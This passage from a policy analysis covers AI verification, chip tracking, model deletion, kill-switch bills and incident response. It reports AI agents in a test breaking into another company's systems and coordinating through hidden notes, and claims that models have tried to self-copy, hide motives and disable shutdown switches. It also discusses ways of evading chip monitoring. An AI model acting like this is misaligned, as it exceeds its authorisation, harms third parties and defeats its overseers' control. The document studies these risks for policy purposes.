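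On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its own location tool, which already covers more than 100,000 processors (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would go further by making chipmakers track advanced chips and report suspected diversions. Several lawmakers want to attach such proposals to the annual defence bill (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

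The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and would allow "periodic" audits as one way to meet it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that owners could move smuggled chips before an announced visit. The objection is sound, though Rehman has no legal training. CTR's audits in Russia came with 30 days' notice, which was tolerable for counting tank containers but would be far too long for chips, which can be moved in a van.

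Large training runs are easier to find because they need so much hardware in one place. Scher and colleagues consider a data centre with the power of 100,000 H100s hard to hide, and they think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty finding fewer than 100. A government could therefore find a leading company's main data centre without much trouble, but would probably miss the few chips needed to run a stolen model.

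### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector who has found the chips still has to work out what they are computing. Suppose a company declares that it uses 5,000 chips only to answer customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that measurements such as power draw may reveal whether the chips are training a new model. Cameras can show whether anyone has moved the chips or tampered with them. Inspectors can also compare the building with its plans to look for a hidden room, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants.

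*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a more direct check. The company declares what its chips did, and inspectors rerun a sample of the work to see whether they get the same result. This can catch a false declaration, but it won't find work on chips that the company never declared.

Both papers identify the same threat to their methods, which is that developers may learn to train large models on many small groups of chips far apart. Inspectors would then have many more sites to find and no obvious building to visit.

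### A proposed agreement between Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues have written the fullest public scheme for combining these checks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to build superintelligence, which they define as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their draft agreement would stop countries from building one, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models.

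The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, and a technical body would run the inspections. The main limits apply to the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, used in training.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and monitoring |
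| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

In the middle band, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve a run in writing before it started. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities, and could exempt uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The ban is strict by the standards of 2025, when developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP.

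To enforce the training limits, the agreement would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. The threshold is based on how long training would take. At low numerical precision and 50 percent efficiency, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that rate, someone with an undeclared group of this size could reach 10²² FLOP, enough to train a small model, in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, enough to train a banned one.

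Governments would have 120 days to find their larger groups of chips, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of types, quantities and serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any transfer, which the technical body would have to approve. Monitoring would begin in the factories, and any factory that couldn't be monitored would have to stop production. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, which makes monitoring production more feasible.

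The technical body could check the declared facilities using inspectors, cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work. It could also require slow connections between chips, since training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If it still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

The scheme is probably weakest on undeclared sites. The draft allows up to 20 "challenge inspections" a year in each country, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The two countries would have to rely on their own spies and on whistleblowers, whom the agreement would protect and offer asylum.

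If a government broke the rules, others could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage, seizure or military strikes. After bombing a data centre, as after the bombing of Fordow, nobody could be sure what had left the building beforehand. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its larger groups of chips or make them permanently unusable.

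Two kinds of technical progress could also weaken the limit of 16 chips. If training across separate buildings worked efficiently, 25 undeclared groups of 16 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, using chips worth roughly $12.5 million. Better methods have also been cutting the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, two H100s could do what 16 do now.

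The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Compliance is hard to verify, since a few people with ordinary computers could continue the research unnoticed. Besides punishing violations, governments could pay researchers to do other work. Scher and colleagues cite a centre that grew out of the Nunn-Lugar program and kept Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work.

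They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but concede that the political will doesn't exist. Remote monitoring that could resist a capable government probably needs another two to five years of development, so inspectors would at first need constant access to the chips.

The agreement is also much better at preventing new models than at controlling existing ones. If it had come into force just before July 2026, its training limits would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing agents it had already trained. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring what models do to become harder, and perhaps impossible, as models grow more capable.

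### Deleting a model

If a company agrees to destroy a dangerous model and an inspector watches an engineer delete the file, the inspector knows only that the file is gone from that disk. There may still be a backup in another city, an earlier version from halfway through training, or a copy that an employee took home.

Computer scientists face a smaller version of this problem when they try to make a model forget particular data. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a system that removes the data from the store used to rebuild the model. It keeps an auditable record, but the record can't show that the data is gone from backups, caches and other copies.

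*ZK-APEX* (2025) uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The owner of a private model can prove, without revealing the weights, that the model was altered as instructed. The proof doesn't show that the old model was deleted, so an archived copy may remain on the device. Neither project was designed to verify the destruction of a whole model, but doing so would be difficult for the same reason, since evidence about one copy can't rule out another.

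Developers might partly get around this by preparing for deletion before training begins. The SL5 draft calls for chips that keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip during computation. If that worked, and nobody had ever held an unencrypted copy, inspectors could supervise the destruction of every key, which would make any forgotten backups unreadable. This would require complete records and secure chips from the first day of training, so it can't help with models that companies have already trained on ordinary hardware.

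Even that won't work for a model whose weights the developer has published. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) treats releasing weights as irreversible, even to a known partner. Scher and colleagues would restrict further large-scale training of openly released models, but not their use.

Destroying hardware is much closer to DTRA's old work. An inspector can check a chip's serial number against the register and watch a machine crush it. Under the draft agreement, even a broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction, and nobody could sell its parts without permission.

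Disabling chips remotely would be quicker, but nobody has a secure system for doing it at scale, and the Chip Security Act wouldn't create one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes shows only that the bill doesn't require them.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, plans to propose something stronger next year. Each advanced processor would need a licence and would have to verify it before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Refusing to renew a licence could then work much like a kill switch. The licensing system could also shut down a hospital's software if an official made a mistake or a hacker took control of it.

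### Containing a system that has got loose

No government is known to have an AI counterpart to the troops who train with DTRA for nuclear weapons accidents, and the technical plans barely address one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft provides for pause orders and military strikes, but not for engineers to help a company that has lost control of its own system.

The easiest case for such a team would be a system running in a single data centre whose operator wants help. The operator can already cut the outside connections and, if necessary, the power. The team would work out which machines and accounts the agents were using, warn anyone they had attacked and preserve the records. It would usually make sense to disconnect the system before deleting anything, because the files might be the only evidence of where else the agents had gone.

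Even this depends on knowing whose system it is. When the attack on Hugging Face began, a response team ready within an hour would have gone nine days without knowing which company to call. Developers might be able to mark their agents' traffic so that a victim could trace it, but the marks would have to work even when an agent was trying to hide.

A government could start with a remote advice service like DTRA's technical reachback. It would need a few engineers on call, secure communications and access agreements with the main developers. This requires no new science, although the team would learn a lot from its early mistakes.

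If an agent had copied a model's weights to rented computers in several countries, the team would need cooperation from each owner and perhaps each government. It could shut down every copy it found but, as with deletion, could never be certain it had found them all.

| Task | Feasible now | Needs research first | No real equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | Guarded sites, isolated networks and limits on outgoing data | Chips that protect weights from physical attack | Recovering every copy after a theft |
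| Detect | Finding very large data centres, and ping-based checks where owners cooperate | Chip identities that smugglers can't fake, and ways to find small groups of chips | A detector that recognises a smuggled model as a radiation detector recognises uranium |
| Inspect | Counting declared chips and checking that they are switched off | Reliable ways to distinguish permitted from banned computing | A single visit that settles what a model will be used for |
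| Eliminate | Destroying chips under supervision | Secure remote disabling, and encryption that makes forgotten copies unreadable | Proof that no copy of an ordinary or published model remains |
| Respond | Specialists on call, and disconnecting a known system with its operator's help | Tracing agents to their developer and containing them across networks | Confirming that a model which has spread is completely gone |

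## Arguments for and against giving an AI safety body operational authority

Governments could start some of this work now, such as counting declared chips or keeping engineers on call, but that doesn't mean the body that tests AI models should do it. Since July 2026, the argument in Washington has mostly been about the narrower question of whether officials should be able to order a company to switch off a model. That authority would be regulatory, not operational, because the company would still switch off the model itself.

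### The bills before Congress

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in at Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The same day, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the FRONTIER Act.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a large developer would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users, stop a model from answering or shut it down. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order the company to use those controls. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, and officials would check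 that it had obeyed, visiting if necessary. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department wouldn't get direct access to the developer's servers.

The FRONTIER Act would also apply to models that a company has not released. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside verifier, who would have 72 hours to tell the secretary about any model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

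Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Barrett (2026) reported in September, in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, that their bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose to pause advanced AI development until the new agency has rules in place. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Of the main bills, this one comes closest to granting operational authority, although "supervise" suggests that someone else would carry out the destruction.

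Other proposals would act before a model reaches the public. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bar developers from deploying advanced systems until they met a federal program's criteria, PYMNTS reports. By contrast, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from the Office of Rep. Sherman, describes a program of grants and monitoring methods that would have no power to block models.

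None of this is law. According to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026), senators told reporters in September that they didn't expect the bills to advance. Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, seems to have tried to speed up his own bill and failed, but the only account of that is a blog post, *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill* (Mark, 2026).

The November elections have improved the odds, since Democrats won both chambers and have chosen Lieu for their fourth-ranking post in the House. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he wants his bill passed before the new Congress meets in January, though it is still in committee. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, so the bill's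 details could change.

An American law can't stop a model in another country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. This is why they want an international agreement, and the Sanders-Casar bill would make it official American policy to seek one. Leading scientists have also called for a new international body to coordinate efforts to contain AI risks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' announcement *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

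The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't mention DTRA or Nunn-Lugar, and neither do the official summaries of the FRONTIER Act and the Sanders-Casar bill. Scher and colleagues cite a centre that grew out of the Nunn-Lugar program, but only as a precedent for paying researchers to do safer work. The analogy between an AI response team and the crews who dismantled missiles is much looser, and the case for these bills doesn't depend on it.

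### Acting on what a test finds

A test that reveals a dangerous model achieves little unless somebody acts on the result. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) quotes several supporters who want the government to have the power to act. One of them, Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, argues that the government must be able to shut down AI systems that threaten national security. This assumes that the developer might not shut the system down unprompted, which is plausible because a company that finds a fault a week before a launch can lose a lot of money by stopping.

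But the body that tests models doesn't also need the authority to act on the results. According to a proposal in the FAS announcement, the NSA both helps set the tests for the federal review of new models and judges models against them, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes, and it could delay a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. Under the proposal, federally funded research centres would do the assessments and the NSA would still make the final decision. The estimated cost is $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that.

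A safety body that designed a test, ran it and then shut down the model that failed would have the same problem, with more at stake. General Caine gave a similar reason for leaving bomb damage assessment to the intelligence agencies. The FRONTIER Act would separate these roles: the outside verifier reports the danger, and the commerce secretary decides what to do. But the secretary may not understand the finding and will need quick advice from someone who does. This is a reason to have technical reachback, which works whether or not the specialists and the secretary belong to the same agency.

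The usual objection is that developers can switch off their own systems. OpenAI's conduct in July gives this some support, because the company moved to contain its agents once it knew what they had done, and later paused some training without being ordered to. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use a kill switch law immediately.

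Supporters of the bill answer that no law makes a company keep a working switch, and that a model may resist. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have been caught trying to do so in three ways, by copying themselves across the internet, hiding their motives and disabling the switch. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who backs the bill, refers to similar behaviour "in controlled testing". This is evidence of what models may attempt, but it doesn't show that an operator with access to the power supply has ever failed to stop one.

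If a developer had lost control of its model, a shutdown order and a fine of $20 million a day would both be useless. The company would need skilled people to find the model's copies and cut them off. The fear that a shutdown switch won't work is therefore a better argument for creating a response team than for passing the bill it is usually used to support.

### Preparing before the emergency

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praises Lieu and Moran for acting "before a crisis forces the question". DTRA's best example of such preparation is the hydrolysis system. The argument assumes that an emergency won't leave enough time to prepare. This seems even more likely with AI, since Edgewood needed six months to build a prototype and the attack on Hugging Face was over in three days.

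Reason describes the AI Kill Switch Act as a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. But the text on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The sponsors used the incident to promote a bill that they had already drafted. (This may also explain why it fits the incident so badly.)

A more serious worry is that a government will prepare for the wrong emergency. The plant at Krasnoyarsk was ready for rocket fuel that no longer existed, and AI systems change much faster than missile stockpiles. This is an argument against buying expensive equipment designed for one kind of model, but a much weaker one against a duty roster, a list of emergency contacts or a yearly exercise, which cost little and would be useful in most incidents.

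The bills mainly establish legal rules. The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials to verify that a company had obeyed an order, but it creates no response team and authorises no money for inspectors. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the FRONTIER Act will produce an "unprepared, underpowered office". It also points out that officials could raise the computing threshold above which the law covers a model, but could never lower it. As training gets more efficient, dangerous models could fall below the threshold.

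A new body may also be unnecessary if existing agencies can do the job. The FBI can seize computers with a warrant, and the Commerce Department showed in June that it could use export law against a model. But Lieu's office calls this an "awkward" use of a law written for something else. Its press release credits the department with the shutdown, but Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that Anthropic shut the model down in response to the order.

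The AI Kill Switch Act is partly consistent with this argument, because it gives the new power to an existing organisation, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Department the only federal authority that could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A company would know whose orders to follow, but if Commerce hesitated, no other department could step in on those grounds. If Congress wanted both bills, it would have to reconcile them.

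A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House plans to act as a "rapid-response body" in an emergency, according to Lau and colleagues. It will use members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence to work out what caused an incident and advise Congress. This could be useful, but the caucus will not take operational steps such as disconnecting servers.

### What fieldwork teaches, and the time it takes

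People who respond to real incidents see things that a laboratory test may miss. For instance, a researcher who had helped investigate the OpenAI agents' message board would know to look for one in the next evaluation. This argument assumes that such lessons reach the people who design the tests, and that a written report wouldn't convey them as easily.

The second assumption is doubtful. METR's report on the July incident came from outsiders who had no part in the response. Their access presumably depended on OpenAI, which is a good reason to give researchers a right to the records, but that right is much narrower than authority to run the response. The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security subpoena documents and testimony, but it wouldn't require the department to share what it learned with the government's own model testers, so the lessons could end up with lawyers instead.

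Response work also takes time away from research. Suppose a safety body has 40 evaluators and an incident occupies ten of them, probably ten of the best, for six weeks. The body then tests the next big model late or badly. This can happen even if everyone there thinks research is important, because an attack in progress will always seem more urgent than a study due in the spring.

Separate budget accounts like DTRA's would be a partial remedy. They stop managers from spending research money on an emergency, but they don't stop the emergency from taking up scientists' time. Operations can also lose out to research, as the 2027 budget requests for DTRA and NNSA show. An AI body might therefore need to protect its response team's budget as well as its researchers' time.

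Brad Sherman's bill would avoid the conflict by funding only research. His office suggests starting with "a few million" dollars to defend against a misbehaving AI system, an amount that wouldn't fund much research or fieldwork.

### Help, orders and honesty

CTR worked on the principle that a government can pay for access it could never demand. The owner of a hazard knows its location and condition, which outsiders often don't, and an offer of help gives the owner a reason to disclose them. The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act rely on penalties instead, which makes sense for American companies because Congress can compel them, as it never could Russia.

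But an order works best when officials know what to ask for. Before the attack, no official would have thought to subpoena the notes that OpenAI's agents were leaving for each other. A company might volunteer that kind of odd finding to engineers who could help explain it.

The large developers don't need money, but the government could offer them security clearances for staff, intelligence about spies or protection from some lawsuits in return for access. CTR's contractors had similar legal protection in Russia. Smaller developers might want money as well. One objection is that a company has less reason to be careful if it expects the government to fix the damage it causes, though the government could bill the company afterwards. A stronger objection is that paying for access doesn't guarantee honest answers, as the Krasnoyarsk plant showed.

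Developers might also share less with a body that can act against them. Companies may be more willing to let the UK AI Security Institute test their models because it can't delay a launch. If it could, cautious lawyers might advise them to share as little as possible. There is little direct evidence for this. The FAS proposal warns that companies may avoid the federal review because they can't see the classified tests or check that officials apply them consistently, but that concern is about secrecy and would apply even if the reviewers had no power.

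The AI Kill Switch Act would make disclosure compulsory, with protections meant to soften the requirement. Officials would keep the information out of public records, and they would have to take voluntary disclosure into account when setting a fine. A company that fixed a minor violation within 30 days would not be in breach.

Another option is to separate the people who help from the people who punish. A response team could promise not to use what it learned to fine the company. But the promise would need an exception for immediate danger to life, which is when a company would be most worried about talking. The problem is worse between governments. Scher and colleagues admit that inspections under their international agreement could leak sensitive information.

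### Misuse and mistakes

Thierer thinks a shutdown power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop a real emergency. Officials might act on weak evidence, or punish a company they dislike in the name of safety. The order against Anthropic in June shows why people worry. A week later, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint that the government had shown almost none of its evidence and that rival models could do the same things. The piece argued that there was no neutral way to settle who was right.

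The best reply is that officials already have a crude power and Congress could replace it with one that has proper limits, though the strength of this reply depends on what those limits are.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | An incident that has already happened | A present or impending catastrophic risk |
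| Duration | No limit stated | 45 days if provisional, 90 if final, renewable on a new finding |
| First challenge | Petition to the same secretary | Hearing at which the secretary must justify the order |
| Largest fine | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

The FRONTIER Act protects companies better than the AI Kill Switch Act in almost every respect. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force while the company waits. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is treated as denied, although the company can still go to court.

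The Kill Switch Act's triggers are also broad. Apart from the exception for testing, a "loss-of-control scenario" can be any case in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. A coding assistant that deletes a customer's files to make an error message go away might qualify. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials couldn't lawfully shut down a whole model over some missing files. But they would decide what was proportionate themselves and would have to defend that decision only after acting on it.

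Reason also warns that rules can do harm even if officials never misuse them. It blames years of approvals and paperwork for America's lack of a commercial drone industry. The comparison fits the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would require developers to satisfy officials before launching. It fits the AI Kill Switch Act less well, because that bill requires no approval to launch. Thierer's other concern, that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety, could apply to both bills.

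Much depends on whether a mistake can be undone. A wrongful halt would cost the company money and could disrupt a hospital that relies on the model, but the company could restart the model the next day because the AI Kill Switch Act would require it to preserve the weights. Destroying a model would be much harder to reverse. The Sanders-Casar summary defines superintelligence partly as matching human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and a determined official could apply that definition to models people already use. If the official turned out to be wrong, the company could recover a destroyed model only from a backup that had been overlooked.

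Scher and colleagues accept that their plan "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they think the current path is riskier. Someone who expects AI to be less powerful than they do, or governments to abuse their authority more, can reasonably disagree.

### The July incident under four designs

Nobody has tried any of the following designs on a real incident, so the arguments about them are inferences from the published timeline, not evidence. The agents' first notes reportedly date from early May, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

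The most modest design is a research and testing body that gives technical advice to the agencies with operational authority. Hugging Face, or the FBI on its behalf, could have sent the attack logs to the body's specialists in AI agent behaviour. They might have recognised the pattern and asked each large developer to check its own evaluations. If Hugging Face had called on the 13th, this could have identified the source up to a week sooner. The attack would still have happened, and the faster identification would have depended on OpenAI taking the question seriously.

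A response team that works by consent could have done all that and also gone to Hugging Face to help. After 20 July, OpenAI would probably have let it in too, to preserve records and warn anyone else the agents had reached. But in May and June OpenAI didn't know anything was wrong, so it had no reason to invite a team. A standing invitation would have been more useful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for independent evaluators inside the leading laboratories. An evaluator at OpenAI would have had about two months to notice the notes, but might not have understood them.

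The third design combines inspection with the power to order a halt. Its inspectors might also have found the notes, and wouldn't have needed an invitation. The halt would have come too late, because officials can't send an order until they know which company to send it to. The attack had ended three days before the public found out on 16 July, and OpenAI started containing the agents on the 20th without an order. An order could have made more of a difference in August, when officials could have decided how long to pause part of OpenAI's training instead of leaving that decision to the company.

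The two House bills would have worked differently. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so the July incident probably wouldn't have counted, as Tom's Hardware and Broadband Breakfast point out. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents broke into another company's live systems. The bill supports that argument by defining red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but it doesn't define "other structured testing". Even if the incident had counted, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, two weeks after the incident became public.

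The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, and a company would have to report "loss of control" of a model even if it happened in a test. An emergency order would have been harder to justify because the known damage at Hugging Face was well below $1 billion. The commerce secretary would have had to argue that the same agents might do something far worse next.

Even with full authority to seize or disable systems, officials would have had to work out whose systems to seize. A wrong guess on 13 July could have taken down an innocent company's service. After the 20th, government technicians in an unfamiliar data centre might have damaged records that investigators later needed. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Sanders-Casar bill's criteria for superintelligence include the capacity to get into secured systems without authorisation,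 which OpenAI's agents had just done. If meeting that criterion alone were enough, the bill might have required officials to supervise the model's destruction while others were still trying to learn what it had done.

Stronger powers would have changed little in July, because OpenAI was willing to stop its agents but didn't know they were the attackers. Such powers would have mattered more if OpenAI had been unwilling. Suppose it had discovered the attack on 12 July and let the evaluation run for another day because the results were interesting. A consent-based team could only have urged it to stop, while an official with the power to order a halt could have ended the attack a day earlier.

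Or suppose the agents had copied a model's weights to rented computers in three countries. The copies would have kept running even if OpenAI had obeyed every order it received. Someone would have had to contact each computer's owner and seize the computer if the owner refused to help. Seizures outside the United States would have required the local government's consent.
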